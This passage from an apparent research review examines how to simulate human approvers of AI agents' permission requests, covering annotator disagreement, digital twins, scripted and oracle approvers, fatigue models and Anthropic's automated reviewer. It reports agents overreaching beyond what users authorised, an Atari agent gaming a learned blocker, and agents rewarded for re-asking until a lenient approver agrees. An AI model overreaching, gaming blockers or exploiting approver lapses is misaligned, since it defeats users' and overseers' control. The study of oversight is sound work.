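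Like Anthropic's testers, a programmer who uses a coding agent at work has to decipher commands, sees few dangerous requests, has other work to finish and gets perhaps hundreds of prompts. The main difference is that the programmer's own files are at risk. In the experiment with a bank's website, 64% of people using their own passwords heeded the warning, compared with 47% of all participants, which roughly doubles the odds. Doubling the testers' odds of catching a dangerous request would raise their catch rate from 13.6% to about 24%. The rate for working programmers could be higher or lower, since no published study has measured it on their own projects.

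## How much do approvers disagree, and does sampling annotators reproduce it?

If a group of approvers catches 60% of bad requests, each person might stop 60% of them, or 60% of the people might stop all of them while the rest stop none. This difference matters when an agent works with the same person all afternoon, and a stand-in for human approvers that copies only the average doesn't reproduce it. Developers can preserve it by sampling annotators, but they first need to know how much people disagree with each other and how much each person's own answers vary.

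### Thirty-four people, seven requests

In the simulated day that Yan designed, 34 people decided on every action. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task.

| Action nobody had asked for | People who allowed it (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 (88%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 (35%) |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 (35%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 (35%) |
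| Read private messages | 12 (35%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 (32%) |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 7 (21%) |

Nearly everyone allowed the call, and four in five refused the public post. On the other five actions, people split roughly one to two. These counts don't show who allowed which actions. The same dozen lenient people may have allowed the insurance, the deletion and both kinds of snooping, or everyone may have allowed about a third of what they saw.

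### Measuring agreement with kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of requests on which two people give the same answer. It flatters approvers, because two people who allow almost everything will agree almost all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*:

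$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the share of requests on which the two people agreed. *P*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would have agreed if each had kept the same approval rate but answered without looking at the request. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Suppose two approvers see the same 100 requests and each denies three, with only one denial in common. They agree on 96 requests, but on only one of the five that either of them denied. Chance alone would give 94.2% agreement (0.97² + 0.03²), so kappa is only 0.31.

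Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of people. If *a*<sub>i</sub> of *n* people allow request *i*, the share of pairs who agree on it is

$$P_i = \frac{a_i(a_i-1) + (n-a_i)(n-a_i-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The average of these shares replaces *P*<sub>o</sub>, and *P*<sub>e</sub> becomes *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the overall approval rate. Yan doesn't report a kappa for the approvals, but the counts in the table are enough to calculate one. The average pair of participants agreed on 58.8% of the seven requests, compared with 51.9% expected by chance, so kappa is 0.14. For the 44 people who saw only the doubtful actions, kappa is 0.09.

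Even this slight agreement depends on the airport call. Without it, kappa for the 34 people falls to −0.02, so knowing which of the other six actions someone faced barely helps predict whether they allowed it. Adding the 11 actions that the task did require, which went ahead 94% of the time, would raise kappa to at least 0.41. These three values come from the same people and decisions and differ only in which actions are counted, so a developer comparing a stand-in's kappa with a human one has to use the same requests for both. James also notes that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one answer dominates, so some researchers also report another measure, Gwet's AC1.

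People can agree very well about the facts behind a permission request. In a separate part of the study, three annotators sorted 120 software tools by what each could do, using only its name, description and list of inputs. Yan reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 for the type of action, such as deleting or spending. Alpha is similar to kappa and also has a maximum of 1, but it is calculated from disagreements. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 for whether a tool handled sensitive data or affected anything outside the user's environment.

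The annotators applied written definitions while the 34 participants used their own judgment, so some of the gap comes from the instructions. But the questions also differ, since people can agree that a tool reads private messages and still disagree about whether to allow it. A developer can reasonably give a stand-in for a human approver one fixed answer about what an action does, but one fixed answer about whether to allow it would hide real disagreement.

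### The same person on another day

Some apparent disagreement between people is inconsistency within each person. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, any two people would disagree about half the time, even though their views didn't differ. To separate disagreement from inconsistency, researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same moral question again. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the choices were repeated with the layout changed. The larger of two studies had 52 participants with usable data. In the three easy cases, they made their usual choice more than 99% of the time. In the three cases that divided people, they did so 86% to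 88% of the time, and only five participants never changed their choice.

Those figures imply that a person who judged a hard case twice gave the same answer at least three quarters of the time. Two different people agreed 50% to 60% of the time. People disagreed with each other much more than with themselves, but both kinds of variation were substantial.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the wavering. In one case, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 when they kept to it. They also wavered more when the two patients were nearly equal on the features the person normally cared about. I expect approvers to behave similarly, answering obvious requests consistently and wavering on close calls.

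Other tasks show a much smaller gap between how often people disagree with each other and how often they disagree with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) took 200 short texts that earlier annotators had disagreed on and had 16 crowdworkers label them, for instance as offensive or not, then label them again two weeks later. The crowdworkers matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7% of the time. Much of the apparent difference of opinion could therefore have been inconsistency.

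Abercrombie and colleagues suggest that when annotators are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they probably hold different views. When they are neither, the question is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotators weren't paying attention. The rule is sensible, but it failed its first test, in which two experts sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones. Their categories didn't match the agreement figures, and the experts barely agreed with each other on the sorting.

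None of the agent studies in the previous section gave a person the same request twice. The closest evidence is that 17 of the 35 rule-writers Yan studied approved at least one action of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. However, the later request was more specific than the earlier question, so some of them may have had a good reason to change their minds. A developer who collects human decisions could easily repeat a few requests to find out whether people answer them the same way each time.

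### Three ways to build a sampled annotator

The most direct method uses recorded decisions. The program can pick one person and use their answers for a whole session, rather than picking a new person for each request, so that how strict or lenient that person is carries through the session. With only 34 people, the estimates are rough. If 12 of them allow something, the true share could plausibly be from 21% to 52%. The recorded decisions also don't cover new requests.

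The second method fills that gap with a model of each user. The model uses a person's past decisions, and sometimes those of similar people, to predict how that person would answer a new request.

The third method is a persona prompt, in which a developer describes a person to a language model and tells it to answer as that person would. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) includes a prompt that starts with a respondent's earlier survey answers, or a profile based on them, and then lists new questions for the model to answer as that respondent. Replacing the survey questions with a permission request would make the model a simulated approver.

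### Predicting a user's permissions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested the second method on permission decisions. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide what data it could share with which tools. Each person got 20 permission questions, and in five of them the assistant also asked for data it didn't need. Participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that occasion only.

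People's willingness to share depended on the subject. They chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment data but 22% of financial data. For entertainment and for smart-home control, 84% to 86% of participants allowed everything or denied everything, compared with 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. Participants were also easily misled about what data the assistant needed. When they wrongly believed it required a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

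Disagreement between people varied just as much. Wu and colleagues report it as a standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no answer is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of people who say yes, and can't exceed 0.5. It was 0.498 for account credentials, a split of about 55 to 45, and 0.125 for music listening history, a split of about 98 to 2. A simulated approver with one noise setting for all requests therefore couldn't match both.

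Their predictor was a language model that received the user's demographics, attitudes to privacy and past decisions, along with high-confidence suggestions from collaborative filtering. Collaborative filtering predicts someone's choices from those of people with similar histories. The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. Always answering "allow" would have been right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were permissions to share.

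Without any of the user's past decisions, the model's accuracy was 66.9%, slightly worse than allowing everything. Accuracy understates the model's performance here, because it still reproduced about 69% of people's refusals, while allowing everything reproduces none. Giving the model the user's decisions on just one to four questions raised accuracy to 77.7%. When the model answered only if it was confident, it was right 94.4% of the time but covered only about a quarter of the decisions.

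The model's accuracy varied widely between users, from 97.6% for the most predictable fifth to 69.7% for the least predictable. For one person, who readily shared travel and health data but not social or financial data, the model did no better than chance. It was also weakest on some of the most sensitive items, with 59% accuracy on payment details. Wijesekera and colleagues likewise found that Android users who decided by context were much harder to predict than those with a fixed habit.

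The test probably also overstates how well the method works. Wu and colleagues scored only the "always" and "never" answers. More than half of the answers applied to one occasion only, and these likely include the decisions people felt least sure about. Participants were also only imagining an assistant, so no real data was at risk.

Even a model that predicts a person's answers accurately must be changed before it can serve as a sampled annotator. A model maximises accuracy by always giving the likelier answer, which removes the person's rarer answers just as a majority vote removes a minority's. A stand-in should instead sample each answer according to its estimated probability, which makes it less accurate as a predictor but more like the person in its behaviour.

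### Digital twins of survey respondents

Researchers have tested persona prompts most thoroughly on surveys, where they call a language model set up to answer as a particular person a digital twin. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) cites an encouraging early study in which Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. The twins reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

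A method can reach that kind of score without modelling individuals. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, compared twins with a trivial rule that predicts the average answer to each question for everyone. The rule beat the twins in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. In the Twin-2K-500 data, which cover 2,058 people, the twins reached 89.0% of people's own retest accuracy and the rule reached 92.6%.

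Ahn and colleagues tested whether digital twins can predict how each person differs from the average. They subtracted the average human answer to each question from both the human answers and the twins' predictions. The twins' predictions accounted for only 1.8% to 10.8% of the variation in people's differences from the average. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) had found a similarly weak link, with an average correlation of 0.20 between twins' and people's answers.

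Human inconsistency explains some but not most of this. The Twin-2K-500 participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation in how their answers differed from the average, 61% persisted and 39% was noise that no twin could predict. Most of the persistent part was specific to the question, such as an unusual fondness for jazz, rather than a general tendency to give high or low answers. A person's own earlier answer captured 58% of this question-specific part, compared with about 10% for the twin.

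Longer descriptions helped only a little. In 18 studies, the twins explained 0.1% of the variation with an empty persona, 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the person's full survey record. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than the older GPT-4.1, though the models in these tests are no longer the strongest available and newer ones may do better.

A developer who wants a twin to stand in for a random member of the public needs the twins as a group to split the way people do on each request, and each twin to answer like the same person across requests. The twins don't need to match particular people. In three of the four datasets, the twins' answers varied too little, with a typical spread only 49% to 63% of the human spread. In the fourth, a political survey, the spread was about right. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) also reports answers clustered towards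 the middle, in a survey on trust in health care. Its twins were less distrustful than people by about 1.4 standard deviations on two questions, a bias that would probably lead an approver to allow too much.

In the 18 studies, Ahn and colleagues found that fine-tuning the model on human answers raised the spread from 63% to 93% of the human level but made the twins less accurate. The tuned twins captured less of what was specific to each person, and their average answer to a question was off by 20.3 points, up from 8.6.

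One partial remedy is to let a twin answer only when it's confident. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), twins of individual crowdworkers answered about half of the survey questions and left the rest to the worker. The twins' answers were off by about one point on a seven-point scale. This approach could work in a product where the user can answer the remaining questions, but during training there's usually nobody to answer them.

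All of these tests used survey questions, so they don't show how well a persona prompt would imitate someone deciding whether an agent may delete a file. They do suggest checking whether the persona predicts a person's decisions better than the overall approval rate for each request does. If it doesn't, the persona adds no useful information about that person.

### An early lesson from AlpacaFarm

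The idea that a simulated annotator can be too consistent goes back at least to *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which simulated the crowdworkers who compare two chatbot responses and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model on such choices, then train the chatbot to score highly with it.

A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another human annotator did (66%), but its answers varied much less than people's. Variability, measured as how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source, was 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.35 for people. The researchers therefore built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts and reversed 25% of the answers at random, which raised variability to 0.43.

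The extra variability changed the results of training. With human feedback, chatbots improved for a while and then got worse as they learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes (over-optimisation). The noisy pool reproduced this rise and fall, but the single GPT-4 prompt didn't, so anyone relying on that prompt would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. Random reversals alone seemed enough to reproduce the effect, though it was strongest when they were combined with the pool.

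The noisy pool was the more lifelike simulator, but training with it produced a worse chatbot than training with the steady GPT-4 prompt. People preferred the chatbot trained with the noisy pool to a reference model 43% of the time, which was no improvement on the 44% before this training. The chatbot trained with the GPT-4 prompt reached 50%, and one trained on human feedback reached 55%. Dubois and colleagues recommend the noisy pool for comparing training methods and the GPT-4 prompt for training a model that people will use directly. The chatbots were small and the tasks simple by current standards, but the distinction still applies to approvers, whose answers can serve either as labels or as part of the agent's environment.

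Their method of adding noise doesn't reproduce human errors, however, because it reverses approvals and denials at the same rate, while human errors lean heavily towards approval. If a quarter of a perfect approver's answers are reversed at random, it catches 75% of dangerous requests and wrongly denies 25% of safe ones. By comparison, Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and ordinary users deny about 3% of all requests.

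### What happens when the agent asks again

A sampled annotator can have the right approval rate and still teach an agent a bad habit. In an invented example, half the annotators in a pool are lenient and allow a certain risky request with probability 0.9, while the other half are strict and allow it with probability 0.1. A single request sent to a randomly chosen annotator then has a 50% chance of approval.

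Now suppose the agent repeats the request after each denial. If the program draws a new annotator every time, each attempt is a fresh 50% chance. If it keeps the same annotator, a denial usually means that the annotator is strict, and the next attempt will probably fail as well. The chance of at least one approval in *k* attempts is

$$\text{new annotator each time: } 1 - 0.5^k \qquad \text{same annotator: } 1 - \frac{0.1^k + 0.9^k}{2}$$

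| Attempts | New annotator each time | Same annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 63.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 82.6% |

After one denial, a new annotator approves the repeated request half of the time, while the same annotator approves it only 18% of the time. Suppose the agent gains one point for an approval and loses 0.3 points for each repeat. Repeating the request then gains 0.2 points on average if the program redraws the annotator and loses 0.12 if it doesn't. Redrawing therefore rewards the agent for asking until it gets a lenient annotator, although in real use it will be asking the same person who already said no.

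A developer who compares only single answers with human data would miss this, because both versions allow 50% of first requests and show the same disagreement between any two annotators. They differ only in how consistent the approver is over a session, so the developer has to draw one annotator at the start of each rollout and keep that annotator to the end.

Even that formula may overstate how much an agent gains by asking again, because it treats each answer from the same annotator as a new decision, with a strict annotator approving one time in ten. People who answer again within minutes probably remember what they said. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators became less consistent as the gap between labels grew, so the inconsistency measured over two weeks is likely to be too high for a request repeated after ten seconds. A stricter version would store the first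 answer and return it until the agent offers new information, which keeps the chance of approval at 50% however often the agent asks. But a stored answer leaves out the fact that people sometimes approve a request just to stop the interruptions.

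## What does an approver built from fixed rules leave out?

Scripted approvers range from a few lines of code that approve everything to simulated users with working hours and changing trust in the agent. The more elaborate ones capture more of what a user wants, but unlike people, they still read every request correctly. Some researchers have therefore added human errors to their scripts. These errors are easy to program, but researchers have mostly had to guess their size and timing.

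### Always yes, and lists of allowed commands

The simplest script gives every request the same answer. Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, includes one called the auto approver. UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, a page of Inspect's documentation, shows the approver's full source code, which returns the decision the developer chose at the start, or "approve" by default. Developers can use it for tools they consider harmless, such as one that reads files, and send other requests to a person.

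For coding agents, a script that approves everything may imitate a human approver more closely than a perfect approver would. Anthropic's testers denied only 13.6% of dangerous commands, which is much closer to the script's catch rate of zero than to a perfect approver's 100%. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, however, the volunteers who saw the fullest prompts caught 75.8% of malicious requests, so they were closer to the perfect approver.

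A script with an allowlist approves only the commands on the list. Inspect's example permits "ls" (which lists files), "echo" (which prints text), and "cat" (which shows a file's contents). The script can reject any other command or pass it to a person. Rules can also depend on the details of an action. For an agent that operates a computer through its screen, a developer can require a person to approve mouse clicks and key presses and let everything else through.

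These rules check what a command is, but not why the agent wants to run it. A rule that allows "cat" by name would let the agent open a shopping list or a file of passwords. Rules can also miss actions hidden inside a larger one. In one mode of Codex, the agent writes a script and proposes only to run it. Inspect applies its rules to that proposal, but not to the calls the script then makes to outside tools.

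Many users set up allowlists for themselves, unlike the other scripts. Anthropic's automated reviewer sets aside any rule that would let the agent run arbitrary code, because those commands would otherwise skip the review. A developer simulating users with allowlists would need their rules and a separate approver for the requests that the rules don't cover.

### An approver that knows the right answer

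An oracle is an approver that knows which actions the user has authorised. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 documented cases of overreach. Their "Oracle User" receives the user's true intent and a list of unauthorised actions. It refuses anything on the list or clearly beyond the intent, and approves the rest. It replies only when the agent contacts it and doesn't volunteer what the limits are.

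In one task, the user wants an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult an online forum, but hasn't authorised it to post there. If the agent asks to read the forum and post the user's code, the Oracle User must approve the first part and refuse the second. A person in a hurry could easily approve both. The Oracle User isn't purely scripted, because a language model compares the request with the list and writes the reply, but its instructions leave it very little discretion.

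Agents consulted the Oracle User before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overreached in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. Consulting it may have reduced overreach, but the agents may also have consulted it more often on tasks where they were less likely to overreach. The researchers say studies with real users are needed before anyone treats the link as causal.

Results with the oracle also show asking for approval in its best case, because the oracle is supposed to refuse every unauthorised action. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action let about 40% of the overreach through. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real users may also change their minds, negotiate, be unavailable, get tired of confirmations or respond to how an agent frames a request.

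Some requests have no obvious right answer to build into an oracle. In one task, the AI agent had to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. A human annotator classed the extra details as unauthorised, but the model that judged the runs did not. Such disagreements were rare, as the two agreed about overreach in 97 of 100 runs, but the researchers had screened the tasks for specific limits, which may have made disagreement less likely.

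Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, tried to measure how much approvers disagree on a harder set of 125 coding-agent actions. Three simulated reviewers labelled every action. They were language models with different personas: one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, which indicates moderate agreement. The cautious and compliance-minded personas agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.71. The pragmatic persona agreed less with both, with a kappa of 0.42 with the cautious one and 0.47 with the compliance-minded one. It labelled 87 actions safe, while the cautious persona labelled 45.

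The figure of 0.52 therefore doesn't show how much people disagree. It depends heavily on how different Turan made the three personas, and replacing the pragmatic persona with a second cautious one would probably raise the figure. It also depends on the actions, since Turan deliberately included 54 ambiguous ones. Turan describes the personas as a proxy for human annotators and says the human figure has not yet been measured.

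A practical problem with oracles is that their decisions depend on whose labels they are built from. In the same data, Turan alone wrote the reference labels, and the majority of the personas matched them on 74% of actions. Although each would be perfectly consistent with itself, an oracle built from Turan's labels and one built from the personas' majority would disagree on about a quarter of the actions.

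### A simulated user with working hours

The simulated user in Proactivity-Gym has preferences and a daily schedule. In Oh and colleagues' simulator, each request contains a message and an explicit list of proposed actions. Fixed rules approve, decline or defer the request based on those actions, the simulated time, the user's persona, earlier decisions and the user's current trust in the agent. Actions that the rules don't cover get no permission. If several actions need approval together and the agent leaves one out, none gets permission. A request gets no decision during the user's sleeping hours.

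The language model that writes the reply imitates the user's speaking style. The environment checks permission against the recorded decision, so a reply that sounds too generous doesn't allow anything beyond that decision.

Each scenario has three personas, who differ in how much they delegate. In one scenario, the user is considering a £150 monitor and needs a £10 cable to go with it. All three personas let the agent read records and keep private notes, but they differ on the next steps.

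| Action | Reviewer | Planner | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a purchase plan to the user's collection | Must ask | Allowed | Allowed |
| Place the £160 order | Must ask | Must ask | Allowed |
| Claim a replacement or a price adjustment | Must ask | Must ask | Must ask |

Unlike the oracle, this design accounts for users wanting different things and not always being there to answer. But the simulated user never overlooks an action. Its decision depends on the list of actions, so a persuasive message can't change it, whereas iPhone users granted more requests when developers explained them. The simulated user also refuses anything unfamiliar, while many Android users accepted permissions they didn't understand.

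The trust setting is a good idea, but trust is hard to model. Oh and colleagues had 30 people read simulated week-long logs and rate their trust in the agent on a five-point scale. The agent's results were always correct, but it sometimes ignored the user's wishes about when to ask, either by acting without approval or by asking when it had been told to go ahead. Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when the agent went from respecting these wishes to ignoring them, but rose by only 1.27 when it went the other way.

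In logs where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. A simulated user whose trust rises as fast as it falls would therefore regain trust too quickly after an agent behaves badly. However, the raters were judging somebody else's experience, so their ratings don't show how a loss of trust changes people's approvals.

### What scripts do well

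Scripts are a good choice when a developer wants to study the agent and keep everything else constant. To test whether an agent respects a denial, for example, a script can refuse every request to delete branches. If the branches disappear anyway, the agent ignored the refusal. With a human approver, the developer would also have to check whether the person had clicked "allow" by mistake.

This consistency also makes agents easier to compare. Zhang and colleagues ran 6,864 trials with 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software. If the approver had become stricter or more tired along the way, that change could have caused some of the differences between agents. A purely rule-based script also costs almost nothing to run, so developers can repeat a test whenever they change the agent.

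A developer can read the rules and work out exactly why a request was denied, provided the software keeps a record. Inspect's log doesn't show the auto approver's decisions for agents that run their own tools, so UK AISI advises developers who want a complete record to use a different approver.

### Adding mistakes one at a time

Because scripts are so predictable, researchers can add a single human fault and measure its effect. An influential early example comes from robotics. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, simulated teachers who compare two short clips of a robot's behaviour and choose the better one. A learning algorithm uses these choices to work out what the robot should do. The researchers knew the true score of each clip, so they could build a perfect teacher and then give it one of five faults:

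- choosing the wrong clip 10% of the time, however obvious the answer
- choosing at random, but with a strong tendency to pick the better clip when the difference is large
- paying more attention to the end of a clip than to the beginning
- skipping a comparison when neither clip is good enough
- calling two similar clips equal

The second fault follows a standard model of noisy choice. If *d* is the difference between the two scores, the teacher chooses the better clip with probability

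$$P(\text{better clip}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

This gives 50% when the clips are equally good, 88% when *d* is 2 and 98% when *d* is 4. Similarly, in the kidney-allocation study by Boerstler and colleagues, people answered easy cases consistently and wavered on hard ones. With the first fault, by contrast, obvious cases go wrong as often as close ones.

The two learning algorithms performed fairly well when the teacher answered perfectly, skipped comparisons or declared ties, but often did badly when the teacher could give wrong answers. On harder tasks, such as teaching a four-legged robot to walk, teachers that skipped comparisons or declared ties were more useful than the perfect one. A likely reason is that the perfect teacher had to pick a winner even when the difference hardly mattered. So an agent can sometimes learn better from a teacher that, like a human, doesn't always pick a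 winner.

These results don't carry over directly to permission requests. The algorithm loses little by discarding a comparison that a teacher skips, but an agent has to wait or find another way to do the task when a person ignores its permission request.

The short-sighted teacher is easier to translate into an approver. It gives each step 90% of the weight of the next, so a step 20 before the last counts for about 12% as much as the last. An approver like this would often miss a danger that depends on earlier events, such as when an agent copies raw invoice data into a harmless-looking report and then asks to send the report.

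Lee and colleagues note that no single fault may match real human behaviour, and that developers can combine the faults. But none of the five represents fatigue, because each stays the same however many questions the teacher has answered.

### A formula for a tired approver

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), simulates an expert who tires while classifying images. The expert's accuracy rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In three example curves, it starts at 80% to 90%, peaks at 90% to 100% and falls towards 50% to 70%. The expert doesn't recover during a session but starts the next one fresh. The researchers based the general shape of the curve on psychological research but didn't fit it to real experts doing these tasks.

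Turan credits this work for the idea and applies a simpler curve to someone reviewing an agent's actions:

$$r = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\cdot\max(0,\; \ell - C)\bigr)$$

*r* is the chance of catching a dangerous action, *ℓ* is the number of actions reviewed so far and *C* is the approver's capacity. An approver with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

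In the simulation, rules and a language model give each action a risk score. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the simulation escalates the rest to the approver. A dangerous action can get through because it scored too low or because the tired approver missed it. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the least danger through.

| Capacity *C* | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
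|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three capacities, asking about every action was worse than asking about 64% to 72% of them. The percentages depend on a broad definition of danger, which covers 83 of the 125 actions. Fifty-two of these are labeled "approval", meaning a person should decide, and a careful person might well allow some of them.

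Turan states plainly that this result follows from the assumed curve and isn't a finding about real people. Each extra request pushes the later ones further back in the queue, where the approver is more tired. Suppose the queue is long enough to exhaust the approver. Let *q* be the chance that an extra request near the start is dangerous, and *p* the chance for each later request. Reviewing the extra request catches *q* × *r*<sub>start</sub> dangers on average, but the delay costs *p* × (*r*<sub>start</sub> − *r*<sub>end</sub>) catches later on. The review is therefore worthwhile only if

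$$\frac{q}{p} > 1 - \frac{r_{\text{end}}}{r_{\text{start}}}$$

With Turan's values, the right-hand side is 0.8, so an early request is worth reviewing only if it is more than 80% as likely to be dangerous as the later ones. The result therefore also depends on risk scores that can identify the safer requests. If the scores were uninformative, escalating everything would be best, because even an exhausted approver catches one in five dangerous requests.

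### Comparing the formula with people

The assumption that approvers start out perfect is hard to defend. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is less than Turan's approver catches when exhausted. People did better in other experiments but weren't perfect. The volunteers who judged 12 requests caught 45% to 76% of the malicious ones, depending on the prompt, and the students in the app-store experiment began at about 89%.

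Turan calls the assumption optimistic and treats the figures for danger let through as lower bounds. The true figures could be much higher. An approver who consistently caught 17% of dangers would let 83% through even if every action were escalated, compared with 57% in the simulation with a capacity of 25.

The advice to ask less often could still be right. If each tester's catch rate really fell from 17% to 5%, the right-hand side of the inequality would be 0.71, close to Turan's 0.8. But the benefit would be much smaller, because keeping the approver fresh would raise the catch rate by at most 12 percentage points, compared with 80 under the formula.

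The formula's decline is also steeper than the one in the app-store experiment. Between the 25th and 65th reviews, Turan's approver goes from catching everything to catching 20%, while the curve fitted to the students' decisions falls from about 80% to 58%. The students' curve also declines from the first warning, with no initial period of perfect attention.

Turan's formula also leaves out other human errors. It covers only dangerous actions, so the simulated approver never denies a harmless one by mistake. It also omits lapses that occur because danger is rare or because the approver trusts the agent. In Turan's set, two thirds of the actions count as dangerous. A person who kept seeing dangerous requests that often would probably become suspicious, but the simulated approver grows more lenient with every review.

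Turan proposes a study to fit the curve to real reviewers. It would need to include sessions in which dangerous requests are rare, because a curve fitted to a set like this one could overstate how alert people are in ordinary use.

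## How closely does a language model match a human approver?

A language model can read a request it has never seen before and compare it with what the user asked for, which fixed rules can't do. Some developers instruct a model to judge requests well, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their products, while others instruct it to act like a person. These goals conflict wherever people make mistakes, because a model that imitates people well has to miss the dangerous requests they miss, which a good judge would catch.

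### A classifier that learned from a human blocker

An early experiment on training agents safely mixed these two aims. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), one of the researchers watched an agent learn to play Atari games and blocked any action that led to a "catastrophe", such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. After about four and a half hours, a classifier trained on the researcher's decisions took over the blocking.

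The classifier stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version of the classifier did much worse. The agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the level. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait in the top right corner until its pursuer killed it, which the classifier didn't block. That position probably looked too different from the training examples. A simulated approver that imitates people well on ordinary requests could fail in the same way when an agent starts making unusual ones.

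The researchers then searched the 20,000 frames of training data for human mistakes. Correcting them took 20 minutes, and the retrained classifier let through about a twentieth as many deaths. This made sense for building a reliable blocker, but simulating the human would have required keeping the mistakes.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how long a person has to watch to produce enough training data:

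$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

Here *t* is the time per decision, *ρ* is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, *ρ* rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same number would have taken 110 days. Permission requests have the same problem. Participants who judged every action in Yan's study took roughly 8 seconds per decision. At that pace, if one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a developer would need about 267 hours of human work to collect 120 dangerous examples.

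### How Anthropic's reviewer decides

A modern language model's training already covers a good deal of what commands do, so it can review them without such a data set. The reviewer in Claude Code works this way. According to Anthropic, the agent can read and search files, and edit those inside the project, without review. The reviewer checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

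The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. When Anthropic tested other combinations, including the explanations and output made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Leaving out the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

A fast filter first answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. It is instructed to consider what a command would really do, including any script it runs. It then checks the action against more than twenty rules and their exceptions, and treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to clean up branches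 doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreach missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cleared about 810 of the 850 ordinary actions that the filter had flagged. This spares users many interruptions, but the step also let through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

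In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but misread what the user had consented to. When one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a shared project), the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's history. It also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later.

Users have an advantage over a model because they know what they meant. When they approve a dangerous command, it's more likely because they didn't read it or didn't realise what it would do. A person and a model could therefore catch the same share of dangerous commands but miss different ones.

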